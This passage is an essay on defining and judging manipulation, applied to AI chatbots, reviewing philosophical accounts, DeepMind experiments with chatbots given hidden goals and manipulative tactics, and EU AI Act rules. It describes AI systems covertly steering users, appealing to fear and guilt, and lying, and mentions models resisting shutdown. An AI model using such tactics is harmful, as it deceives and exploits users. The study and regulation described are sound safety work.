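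Both definitions fail to count some nagging as manipulation. Suppose the assistant gives a man the correct figure of 4 percent and then sends him thirty reminders a day until he books an appointment. This isn't manipulation on the hidden-influence account, because the nagging is open. On Tarsney's account it is neither deception nor manipulation, because the man has no false beliefs and would endorse going. Nagging him in the same way into an operation he would not endorse would be manipulative on Tarsney's account, so the problem for that account arises when the nagger is right.

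One reply to Tarsney concerns his definition of deception. Berger, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions based on behaviour alone include simple and less dangerous cases, and say little about what goes on inside a system that deceives people strategically. Berger suggests that a system strategically deceives someone if three things are true:

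- Its behaviour gives her a false belief, or keeps her from a true one.
- It has something like a belief that the claim is false.
- It acts as it does because it has something like a desire for her to believe the claim, and something like a belief that this behaviour will make her do so.

The lie about the employer could meet these conditions, however much good it did. But the reply doesn't change Tarsney's definition of *manipulation* or address the thirty reminders.

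The definition could be repaired by asking whether the person would endorse the *method* as well as the choice. Under this test, if the man is glad he went but resents the reminders, the assistant manipulated him. The test also sensibly implies that the wife whose husband asked her to tell him there were no cigarettes in the house did not manipulate him, since he endorsed the lie in advance. But manipulation would then depend on how forgiving people are. The retired card player who enjoys being fooled would endorse nearly any trick, so hardly anyone could manipulate him into seeing a doctor.

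Tarsney's definitions also cover some honest statements. Suppose a medical chatbot accurately tells a nervous woman that a drug causes serious bleeding in one patient in 5,000. It explains that the drug is much more likely to prevent a stroke, but she panics and refuses it. She would endorse taking it if she had a week with all the evidence. Under these definitions, the warning is manipulative if it tends to have this effect on her. An honest mistake can also be manipulative, as when a chatbot overlooks a published study and recommends the wrong treatment. Tarsney is willing to include behaviour that we wouldn't ordinarily call manipulative in people. That may be reasonable for a safety standard, but it doesn't describe well what "manipulative" means.

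### The verdicts compared

The table shows whether the influence was manipulation under each definition. Tarsney's definition covers only statements, so its versions of the cases replace the canteen manager with an ordering assistant that lists fruit first, and the friend with a chatbot that tells the same lie.

| Definition | Fruit by the till | Lie about the check-up | Adviser's honest recommendation |
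|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm alone | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden influence | Yes, unless the nurse could easily have noticed its effect on her | Yes | No |
| Induced mistake | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Carelessness about revealing reasons | Yes | Yes | No, unless he would have used any method that worked |
| Gorin's four conditions | Yes | Yes | No, unless he cared only about his fee |
| Cluster of features | Weak case | Yes, though less typical than a con man's lie | No |
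| Movement away from endorsed choices | No, if the nurse would endorse buying the apple | No, if she would endorse going, but it is deceptive | No, if the client would have endorsed investing |

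## Whether beneficial manipulation is wrong

Someone who leaves harm out of the definition of manipulation can still think that harm is what makes it wrong. On that view, the friend who lied to the woman with the lump manipulated her but did nothing wrong, because he saved her life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case. Tonya has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner, but she is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. To fill in the details, suppose she has been at her sister's for three weeks when her partner rings to apologise, and she starts packing. Irving, who helped her move out, reminds her of the danger, but she won't listen. So he goes on about the van he hired and the pay he lost until she feels so guilty that she unpacks. He knows that although she owes him thanks, she isn't obliged to do what he wants.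 A year later she is safe and much happier.

### If harm were all that was wrong with it

If manipulation is wrong only because it is harmful, then helpful manipulation is never even pro tanto wrong, which most people find implausible. Noggle points out that paternalistic nudges may still be wrongfully manipulative even if they help people, and he thinks this explains why the harm-only view has few if any defenders.

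The dispute over nudges is weaker evidence than it looks. Critics may doubt that nudges help much, or worry about what a government would do next with the same techniques, and both are worries about harm. Irving's case is better evidence because we can stipulate that he helped, and it still seems that he should have stopped Tonya honestly if he could.

There is still a fair case for the harm-only view. Its defenders should start by replacing actual harm with expected harm. They can then say that the swindler who sold the mining shares did wrong even though his customer got rich, because she was likely to lose her money.

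They can also count less obvious harms. Tonya's partner may have controlled her through guilt, and a friend who does the same could make her easier to control in future. If she realises what Irving did, she may stop trusting him when she needs him. If staying away benefits her by 100 points and the guilt trip harms her by 5 in these ways, Irving has left her 95 points better off than if he had done nothing, but 5 points worse off than if he had persuaded her honestly. So someone who cares only about harm can agree that he should have used an honest method if one would have worked.

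Helpful manipulation might also feel wrong without being wrong. Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* suggests that, if welfare is what matters, the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb. It generally works well because people know their own interests, but it can lead to serious errors when the manipulator is well informed and genuinely cares about the other person's welfare. Irving meets both conditions. Our discomfort with what he did could be like a driver's unease about running a red light on an empty road.

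To test whether only harm matters, suppose Irving knows that an honest talk and a guilt trip would work equally well and have the same later effects on Tonya. If only harm mattered, either would be fine, but surely he should talk to her honestly. A defender of the harm view could reply that nobody is ever in this position, so our intuitions about it are unreliable.

Parmer (2024) raises a related objection in *Manipulation in Work and Play*. If only the resulting pleasure and pain matter, nobody can justifiably criticise an act simply for being manipulative, yet people often do. They could all be misapplying a rule of thumb, but anyone who holds the harm-only view would then have to explain why so many people make this mistake. The view is probably false, though it deserves more defenders than it has.

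### Tonya's autonomy

A more popular explanation is that manipulation is wrong because it undermines people's autonomy. Tonya's case is awkward for this explanation, because Irving seems to have supported her autonomy by helping her carry out her own decision. Gorin has a similar example, in which a severely depressed patient finds it hard to make the choice that fits her considered judgment. Her doctor gets her to make it by exploiting the way people react to different descriptions of the same risk. Gorin thinks the doctor's wording stands in for the reasoning that her depression has impaired.

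According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who think manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy can respond in two ways. They can insist that Irving did nothing wrong in any respect, or they can say that he reduced Tonya's autonomy that evening but increased it overall, so what he did was wrong in one respect but justified on balance. The second answer is more believable, though it won't satisfy anyone who thinks we may not undermine a person's autonomy even to give her more of it later.

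Both answers assume that the decision to leave was really Tonya's and that the wish to go back was only a temptation, but she may have changed her mind. Suppose instead that Tonya had decided after months of thought to stay in a safe but loveless marriage, and then one evening started packing to leave. If Irving guilt-tripped her into staying, he would again be holding her to a considered decision, but few people would praise him for supporting her autonomy. We probably approve of him in the original case largely because leaving was so good for her.

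Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation undermines autonomy, and she also argues that an autonomous person would not rationally reject all manipulation. She writes that it is "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is romantic love, which often involves manipulation and may even require it. Patricia Greenspan similarly thinks that autonomy is not such a central concern in small-scale relationships, though it still puts important limits on them. If Buss is right, Irving may have wronged Tonya, but not mainly by damaging her autonomy.

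Her example may not show as much as she wants. A woman might be happy for a man to wait two days before answering her message so that he seems less keen, and still object to anyone using guilt to determine where she lives. Tonya could have enjoyed such games when she met her partner and still have good reason to reject his later manipulation. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy can accept that some manipulation is welcome and that the welcome kind isn't wrong.

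### Imposing an end on her

Massimo Renzo (2025) argues that a manipulator uses someone's own ability to reason and choose as a means to his ends. A con man does this when he gets a customer to work out for herself that she should hand over her savings. The argument applies less clearly to Irving, who wanted Tonya to do what she had already decided to do. Renzo replies that a person who manipulates someone into achieving her own goal is "still imposing" an end on her. Here the end is that Tonya carry out her decision, and Irving doesn't treat her as free to choose whether to do so.

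Irving would have had the same goal if he had persuaded Tonya honestly, so having that goal can't be what was wrong. He imposed it on her, because he meant the guilt trip to work whether or not she saw a good reason to stay away. That explains why he shouldn't toss a coin to choose between a guilt trip and an honest talk. An honest talk leaves the decision to her, even if she makes the same choice.

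Renzo's account explains how Irving could wrong Tonya while helping her, but not how serious the wrong was. Irving imposed one decision on her, whereas her partner might have imposed hundreds if she had gone back.

The account is related to Kant's idea that we must not treat people as mere tools, but some versions of that idea are too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against concluding that people may influence each other only by cold, intellectual argument. If Irving had burst into tears because he was terrified for Tonya, his tears would have shown her how dangerous he thought her partner was, and it would be harsh to say he was using her.

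Noggle instead argues that manipulation is bad because it induces mistakes, and mistakes are bad. Irving led Tonya to make the small mistake of feeling too guilty, and saved her from a much bigger one. This explanation makes his behaviour look fairly harmless, but it may not fully capture how people experience manipulation. If Tonya found out, she would probably mind that Irving made her feel too guilty on purpose more than she would mind the excess guilt itself.

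### Whether he infringed another right

Sophie Gibert (2023) denies that manipulation is wrong in itself. Parmer quotes her as saying that it is wrong if, only if and because it infringes one of the target's *other* rights, specifically a right against interference. In one of her examples, a saleswoman shows a man expensive suits first so that he will pay more for a tie. In another, a basketball player taunts her opponent for playing it safe, and he starts taking foolish risks. Gibert thinks that both men reason worse as a result but that nobody has wronged them, even slightly.

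On this view, whether Irving wronged Tonya depends on how he manipulated her. If he had falsely told her that her partner already had a new girlfriend, he would have infringed her right not to be misled. Gibert appeals to this right in a case where Molly wants to date Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him.

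It is harder to find a right that the guilt trip infringed. Perhaps Tonya has a right not to have friends press her about her relationship once she has told them to stop, but Irving could infringe that right with honest arguments too. If the guilt trip infringed no other right, Gibert has to say that it was not wrong at all.

Parmer objects that Gibert doesn't have a general theory of these rights, so adding one to handle an example looks ad hoc. Such a theory would also have to forbid misleading people while allowing others to manipulate them, and that distinction is hard to make. There may also be a right against manipulation itself. Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, argues that people who care about dignity and people who care about welfare should both be prepared to accept such a moral right, for different reasons. If this right exists, Irving infringed it, and there is no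 need to look for another.

Parmer thinks that some of the tactics in Gibert's examples are more controversial than she allows, and that the conventions of business and sport may excuse the rest. Boxers are allowed to knock each other out, but that doesn't show that knocking someone out is usually acceptable. This is a good answer about the basketball player, whose opponent chose to play a competitive game, but it is less convincing about the saleswoman, whose customer only wanted to buy a tie.

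### Manipulation as a social lubricant

Cohen (2025) accepts that manipulation is often morally bad but denies that it is inherently so. He calls it "not even typically bad" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, begins by arguing that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. But every case could still be wrong for one reason or another, so Cohen also needs examples of manipulation that are not wrong in any way.

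Cohen gives possible examples of beneficial manipulation from everyday life. A small girl refuses to change out of her pyjamas, so her parent tells her that dressing faster than the parent would show she is "truly a grown up". The parent is now late for a meeting, and sends a sensitive colleague a slightly dramatic account of the delay so that the colleague won't feel disrespected. Cohen calls manipulation a "social lubricant" because it helps people cooperate and understand each other where reasoning would fail or make things worse. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, adds that manipulation is often essential for politeness and protecting people's privacy, so it can be a way of respecting them.

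The parent with the pyjamas is a good example, although the text message is less innocent because it contains an exaggeration. But under Cohen's cluster account, many mild influences are manipulation. People who use the word more narrowly could agree that these influences are harmless but deny that they are manipulation, so the disagreement is partly about what "manipulation" means.

It makes less difference in Irving's case, because nearly everyone would count a guilt trip as manipulation. If Cohen is right, calling it manipulation doesn't by itself give us a reason to object. We would have to say what was bad about it, for example that Irving exploited a weakness of Tonya's, and weigh that against the good it did.

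### Outweighed wrongs and cancelled wrongs

Someone who thinks Irving acted rightly can mean that he did something wrong for a good enough reason, or that he did nothing wrong at all. Promises show the same difference. A man who misses lunch with a friend because he stopped to help at a car crash has a good reason to break his promise, but he should still ring to apologise. If the friend had already told him not to come, he would not be breaking a promise by missing lunch.

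The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that we should presume manipulation is wrong, but that this presumption sometimes fails. A play that works on the audience's emotions wrongs nobody, and neither does a footballer who pretends to go left and then goes right. When the presumption holds, the manipulation is pro tanto wrong, but it can still be the right thing to do if it prevents some great harm and there is no less wrongful way of preventing it.

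On this view, Irving's guilt trip probably involved a wrong that was outweighed. He had a reason to try honest arguments first, as he did, whereas a poker player has no reason to ask his opponent to fold before bluffing. Irving also seems to owe Tonya an explanation once she is safe.

Gibert uses a similar test to argue that manipulation isn't presumptively wrong. In her example, a negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. Nobody owes him an apology, and Gibert takes this as a sign that there was nothing wrong with manipulating him. Parmer answers that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, though locking people up is normally a serious wrong. He lost his right to object to either when he took hostages, but Tonya has done nothing to lose her right to object.

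### If she had asked him to

Suppose Tonya had told Irving, on the day she moved out, to do whatever worked if she ever started packing, including making her feel guilty if he had to. He would then be in a similar position to a coach she had hired to push her.

Cohen observes that coaches manipulate athletes to get the best out of them. A runner who gives up too easily might tell her new coach to taunt her and to lie about how many laps are left. When he does, he is doing what she pays him for. Some people trick themselves, for example by setting their alarm clocks ten minutes fast (another of Cohen's examples), but the runner would find this hard because she can't easily make herself lose count of the laps.

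If manipulation requires a method that the target wouldn't endorse, the coach doesn't manipulate her. But she might well tell her friends that he manipulates her brilliantly. It seems simpler to say that he does manipulate her and that her consent keeps this from being wrong. Renzo's objection also doesn't seem to apply here, because the coach is using a method she chose to pursue a goal she set.

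The runner's consent covers only some methods, however. As Parmer notes, letting someone into your house doesn't give him permission to destroy your property. The coach may call the runner lazy, but he may not threaten to tell her husband about an affair. Her boss also couldn't justify using the same taunts to make her work late by pointing out that she accepts them from her coach. Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and the runner agreed to the taunts only in her relationship with her coach.

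Tonya's request is harder to interpret than the runner's, because it was about a time when she would want Irving to leave her alone. The request is useless if she can cancel it just by telling him to stop, but if she can never cancel it, she has given him permission to manipulate her for the rest of her life. A reasonable compromise is that he may hold her to it for a few days while she is upset, but not a year later, when she has thought calmly and wants to try again. If he manipulated her then, he would have to justify it by the danger she was in, not by her permission.

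Approving of something afterward isn't the same as consenting to it. In the original story, Tonya might learn what Irving did and be glad he did it. She might also forgive him, but then she would be accepting that he had wronged her.

Consent can keep manipulation from being wrong even when the manipulation does harm. If a runner agrees to let her coach taunt her, and she tries so hard to prove him wrong that she tears a muscle, she may have good reason to complain that he ignored her limp, but she can't reasonably complain that he taunted her.

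### The difference harm makes

Harm can make wrongful manipulation much worse. Imagine that Tonya's partner rings back and talks about how lonely he is and how much he has spent on her, until she returns to him out of guilt. Within a month he has put her in hospital. He and Irving both used guilt to change her mind, but what her partner did was far worse, partly because he was selfish and partly because it led to her injury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation in relationships can lead to subordination and abuse, which is a good reason to take even minor examples seriously.

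Benefit can justify manipulation if it is large enough and there is no honest way to get it. Suppose an honest talk has a 50 percent chance of keeping Tonya away and a guilt trip has an 80 percent chance. The additional 30 percentage points could easily justify the guilt trip if her partner might kill her, but not if she were only thinking of going back to a boring job. And if the honest talk also had an 80 percent chance, Irving would have no excuse for the guilt trip, however much good it did.

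Irving has to decide using what he knows at the time. If Tonya unpacks and her partner comes to her sister's house the next morning and attacks her, the guilt trip will have turned out terribly, but he may still have been right to try it.

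## Harm in AI safety experiments and in law

Irving could judge whether a guilt trip would help Tonya because he knew her well. Researchers testing a chatbot, and officials deciding whether to fine the company behind it, have to judge thousands of its conversations with people they have never met. Researchers look for harm, or signs of it, when they measure how dangerous a manipulative chatbot is. Lawmakers use harm to decide which manipulation is bad enough to ban.

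### Nine experiments with 10,101 people

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. In each one, the researchers divided participants at random into three groups of roughly equal size:

- The first group talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
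- The second group talked to a chatbot that also had a hidden goal, but had no instructions to use those tactics. The researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- The third group didn't talk to a chatbot, and read information cards that favoured one side.

Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation or the cards. They could then act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a riskier one, and could then stake a real $1 bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could spend their bonus on a trial. (The amounts are for the American participants.) The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and explained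 this at the end.

The researchers measured the chatbots' methods as a sign of process harm and, separately, their effects as a sign of outcome harm. They looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, maligning other groups, false promises and false urgency. They compared another AI model's judgements with human ones on 499 replies, then used the model to search the policy conversations for these tactics. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of replies from the chatbot instructed to use them, and in 8.8 percent of replies from the chatbot given only a hidden goal.

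Although one chatbot used these tactics more than three times as often, the two often had similar effects. In the policy experiments, both were better than the cards at changing people's opinions and getting them to sign petitions. In the finance experiments, both got more people than the cards did to switch to the other fund and to stake their bonus. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any of these measures. The more manipulative chatbot was better than the other only at strengthening a preference that people already had.

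On health, by contrast, the more manipulative chatbot got more people to switch supplements than the other chatbot or the cards did. The chatbot with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Neither chatbot made a significant difference to whether people spent their bonus or asked for advice.

Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position if it had appealed to their fear or guilt, but more likely to change their beliefs if it had maligned other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, uncorrected for the number of comparisons made. A chatbot may also appeal to fear because someone is already resisting its other arguments, in which case the appeal would not have caused the resistance.

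The results for participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests a chatbot on Americans can't assume that it will affect Indians in the same way.

### Changed minds and harmed people

None of these effects shows that a chatbot harmed anyone. In the finance experiments, the researchers had the chatbots argue for the steady fund with some participants and for the risky fund with others. A 25-year-old who moves her pension into shares may be better off, and so may a 70-year-old who moves his savings out of them. The researchers would count both moves as successes for the chatbot. In the policy experiments, the chatbots also argued for a policy with some people and against it with others.

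Like Smith and colleagues, Akbulut and colleagues measured whether chatbots changed participants' minds, because they could not ethically cause participants real harm. They call this measure "persuasive" efficacy, since the chatbots may have changed people's minds with ordinary arguments as well as manipulative ones. The measure is a reasonable warning sign, because a chatbot that can't change anyone's mind can't do much harm through persuasion.

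The study is also limited because it had no honest chatbot. The chatbot in the second group was not supposed to deceive anyone, but it hid its goal, and Smith and colleagues count covertly steering people towards a hidden objective as manipulation. The two chatbots may have had similar effects because both were manipulating people, or because plain arguments produced most of the effect in each case. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. Akbulut and colleagues also explicitly leave aside the question of when rational persuasion causes harm.

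This gap is easier to see in Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), which describes one AI model that gives someone facts and improves her health, and another that frightens someone into a decision that damages their health. Both the method and the result differ between the two examples, so a reader can't tell from them whether the method or the result makes the second one manipulation. King defines beneficial persuasion as using facts to help people choose in their own interest, and harmful manipulation as exploiting weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. Neither definition covers an AI model that frightens a man into having a tumour removed, or one whose accurate advice turns out badly.

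### An experiment that separates method from benefit

A simple game could supply the missing cases. A red wheel and a blue wheel each pay £2 when they win. One wins 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and a coin toss decides which is which. Before each game, a computer spins the red wheel once and shows the result only to a chatbot. If red wins, there is a 70 percent chance that it is the better wheel, and if it loses, there is a 70 percent chance that blue is.

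The chatbot recommends whichever wheel the evidence favours. With 1,000 participants, it honestly reports the test spin and explains that such evidence is misleading three times in ten. With another 1,000, it uses the same rule but falsely says that it has watched a hundred spins and that the participant has only ten seconds to choose. A third group gets no advice, to show what people would do on their own.

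| | Chatbot recommends the better wheel | Chatbot recommends the worse wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Honest method | About 700 people | About 300 people |
| Manipulative method | About 700 people | About 300 people |

Chance determines whether the chatbot's advice is good, so the method and the benefit vary independently. A participant who follows the advice and switches to the better wheel raises her chance of winning by 40 percentage points, which is worth 80p on average. One who switches to the worse wheel loses the same amount.

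Testers would flag about 300 conversations with each of the two chatbots that recommended the risky treatment, so counting bad results would not show which one was lying.

The researchers could also show people the transcripts and tell only some of the people whether the advice was good. If people think harm is part of manipulation, learning that the advice was good should make them less willing to call the lying chatbot manipulative, and learning that it was bad should make them more willing to call the honest one manipulative.

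A second version could test whether manipulation makes people respond less well to evidence. The test spin would be strong evidence in games where the wheels win 90 and 10 percent of the time, and very weak evidence in games where they win 55 and 45 percent of the time. People who talk to the honest chatbot should follow its advice more often when the evidence is strong. If people who talk to the lying chatbot follow weak and strong evidence equally often, the researchers will have measured a loss of judgement without relying on a list of forbidden tactics or on anyone's winnings.

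The researchers could pay everyone the full £2 afterwards and explain the lies, so nobody would lose money. The main drawback is that the bad recommendations are still reasonable given the chatbot's information, so studying *foreseen* harm would require another kind of decision, such as whether to give the £2 to charity. An honest chatbot could make an accurate case for giving, even though anyone it persuaded would predictably end up with less money.

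### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, and a case must meet all four for the ban to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

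The first condition is that someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This law therefore does not cover the friend who lied to the woman with the lump, but it could cover a company whose chatbot told her the same lie, if the other conditions were also met.

The second is that the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Commission's original proposal for the Act mentioned only subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly to notice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of the other two.

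"Purposefully" is slightly misleading, because nobody has to intend the manipulation. The guidelines cover a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, or because those techniques earn it higher scores in training. But they generally exclude a chatbot that makes things up by accident, as long as the company has warned users and added safeguards, and the chatbot is neither intended nor used for a sensitive purpose such as health advice.

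Third, the technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes a decision she would not otherwise have made. An ordering assistant that lists fruit first probably doesn't impair anyone's ability that much.

Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause, or be "reasonably likely" to cause, significant harm to the person herself, another person or a group. The Act is broader in this respect than a harm criterion, which considers only the target. If a chatbot deceives a man into handing over his mother's bank details and a thief empties her account, the harm to his mother counts under the Act.

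Under the last condition, a company can break the law with a manipulative chatbot that is reasonably likely to do serious harm, even if nobody has suffered yet. Under the guidelines, it also matters whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable precautions. The guidelines exclude harm from outside factors that the company could neither foresee nor control. If a chatbot's lie sent the woman to a clinic and a car hit her outside, the accident would not make the lie illegal.

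Here is how the conditions would probably apply if an AI system were responsible for some familiar cases.

| Case | Manipulative or deceptive technique? | Distorted decision? | Significant harm, actual or likely? | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lie about a compulsory check-up, which saves a woman's life | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A lie that sells someone almost worthless mining shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
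| An honest recommendation of a fund that later falls | No | No | Possibly | No |

Helpful manipulation and harmful honest persuasion are both legal under this article. The lie about the check-up is legal because it does no significant harm, and the honest recommendation is legal because it involves no manipulative technique.

The guidelines give their own example of helpful manipulation. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking, which some of them find stressful and uncomfortable. The Commission lists the chatbot among "manipulative, deceptive and exploitative" systems that are not likely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. So the Commission treats harm as a condition for banning manipulation, not as part of what manipulation is.

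It adds that the chatbot makes "no hidden attempts to influence decision-making beyond promoting healthy habits". This is a strange defence, since subliminal techniques are hidden by definition, and it amounts to saying that hidden influence is acceptable if it is good for people. The Commission gives a better reason for allowing another of its examples, a programme that uses subliminal techniques to teach foreign languages. That programme works openly, and users can choose whether to agree to it. This reason doesn't apply to a smoker who never agreed to hidden messages, but Article 5(1)(a) still gives him no grounds for complaint unless significant harm is likely.

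### Lawful persuasion

The guidelines describe lawful persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to decide for themselves. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. The financial adviser's recommendation clearly fits this description, and so would a chatbot's accurate but upsetting account of the risks of smoking.

The Commission notes that, in a consumer law case, the Court of Justice held that even accurate information can mislead people if a company presents it in a distorting way. The Commission suggests using consumer law as a guide to the AI Act, so if an airline's rival used a chatbot that listed true stories of plane crashes, it probably could not defend the chatbot by pointing out that the crashes happened.

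Some of the guidelines' remarks mix the method of influence with the question of who benefits. According to them, manipulation often aims to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense, whereas persuasion aligns both sides' interests. That describes many cases, but it would be a bad test for manipulation, since an honest appeal for charity also leaves the donor with less.

Consent also matters in medicine. Under *Recital 29* of the AI Act, part of its explanatory introduction, the bans should not affect lawful psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation that follows medical standards, such as explicit consent. A psychologist could therefore use subliminal techniques on a patient who had agreed to them. The patient is much like the runner who asked her coach to taunt her.

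### Bans that do not require harm

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two bans to Article 5 but left the ban on manipulation unchanged. One covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and the other covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A company breaks the second ban if it sells a system for that purpose, or if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards.

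Neither ban requires anyone to prove significant harm. According to the regulation's introduction, fake intimate images can do lasting psychological damage, so harm is a large part of the reason for banning them. But a woman who finds such an image of herself doesn't have to show that it damaged her, and a company can't defend itself by arguing that it didn't.

These bans show that lawmakers can worry about harm without making it a condition of every offence. They are not about manipulation, since no one is trying to influence the choices of the woman in the picture, but the EU could have written its ban on manipulation the same way, for example by forbidding subliminal messages to anyone who has not agreed to receive them.

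Other laws already do something similar for particular kinds of manipulation. The Commission points out that EU consumer law has no threshold of significant harm. Officials only have to prove that a company's practice was likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that it changed anyone's behaviour. The Digital Services Act bans "dark patterns" on online platforms, which are designs that mislead or pressure people into actions they may not want to take.

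### Harmful manipulation in the rules for AI developers

AI developers have to consider manipulation before they know whether it will harm anyone. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they describe the code as a voluntary way for companies to meet their legal duties and say the chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, those developers must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and loss of control.

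Akbulut and colleagues say that the code, like the AI Act, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that tests before release need to examine the method too, because testers can reliably observe a model's behaviour at that stage but not its outcomes. For example, a company can count how often its model threatens or lies to people in a test, but it can't wait ten years to find out whether people lost their savings.

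Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a company policy for dealing with severe risks from its models. It defines "critical capability levels" as abilities that could raise the risk of severe harm if Google took no precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google's description of models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes situations.

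The April 2026 version links the risk of manipulation to misuse that could reasonably result in large-scale harm. It also introduced lower "tracked" levels for some other dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, but not for manipulation. If a model reaches the critical level, Google can release it only after deciding that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

Google wants to know what someone could do with a model if they tried, which is a different question from whether a particular conversation was manipulative. Suppose a model is extremely good at explaining the evidence for vaccines. It manipulates nobody by doing this, but a person with bad intentions might be able to use the same skill to argue against vaccines with invented evidence. So it makes sense for Google to measure how well its models change minds, even though changing someone's mind is not in itself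 manipulation or harm.

The focus on large-scale harm makes sense too, because severe risks need the most expensive precautions. But a company that finds no severe risk has not found that its model is honest. A shopping assistant that lies to every customer about how many items are left in stock would be nowhere near Google's critical level. Other rules have to deal with that, such as consumer law or a company's own standards. (OpenAI's commitment against manipulation, for example, makes no exception for the helpful kind.)

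### A threshold for penalties

A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because violations interfere the most with other people's freedom and lead to the highest fines.

The size of the fines is the best argument for requiring significant harm. Philosophers still disagree about whether moving fruit is manipulation, and a company shouldn't risk a €70 million fine over the answer. Without a harm requirement, officials might also spend their time investigating apps that understate how far a runner has left to go, instead of chatbots that steal people's savings. The requirement can be useful in these ways even if it isn't part of a correct definition of manipulation.

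Critics can fairly object that Article 5 does not cover a lot of covert influence. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic commentary on the article, describes its restrictive scope as limited. Under the guidelines, the number of people a practice affects matters to some extent, but its effects on individuals should always be significant. Suppose a chatbot tricks two million people into paying €5 each for nothing. The company gains €10 million, but probably nobody has suffered significant harm.

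Consumer law would cover that trick, so the gap is smaller than it first appears, but it is larger outside commerce. For example, a charity opposed to divorce might run a free chatbot for unhappy couples. The chatbot claims to be neutral but secretly steers them towards staying together, and exaggerates how badly children do after a divorce. Some users end up happier and others don't, and nobody can tell which of them would have been better off apart. Officials would find it very hard to show that significant harm was likely, but many of the couples would be furious if they found out about the steering.

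Politics raises the same problem. A chatbot could covertly persuade 2 percent of its users to change their votes without hurting anyone or costing them any money. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, to which broader harm to society may add. It is unclear whether a few thousand changed votes would be enough harm on their own.

The ban took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of Article 5. This doesn't show that the harm requirement is preventing enforcement, because the same report describes enforcement as spread across many authorities, and companies may have avoided the most obvious violations.

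A right against manipulation would instead be based on the method used. Cass Sunstein has argued for such a moral right, and discusses what to do about manipulation in his 2025 book, *Manipulation*. If the law fully recognised the right, the couples could complain that the chatbot had secretly steered them, without having to show that it had made their marriages worse. Trespass works like this in English law. A landowner can sue someone who crosses her field without permission even if he damages nothing, although a court may award her only a token sum.

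But manipulation is much harder to recognise than trespass, because it has no clear boundary as a field does. A general right against manipulation might cover the parent who told a small girl that dressing quickly was grown up. In *Manipulation As Theft*, Sunstein is more cautious about a legal right than a moral one for this sort of reason, and thinks lawmakers should probably begin by banning particular practices. The EU's ban on fake intimate images takes that approach in another area.

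Lawmakers could also keep harm as a condition for the largest fines but not for every penalty. Many countries treat driving this way. A driver who speeds pays a modest fine even if the road is empty, and faces a far more serious charge if she kills someone. Similarly, a regulator could order the company behind the stop-smoking chatbot to tell its users about the hidden messages, and fine it a small amount if it refused. The company whose chatbot sold worthless mining shares could still be fined 7 percent of its turnover.

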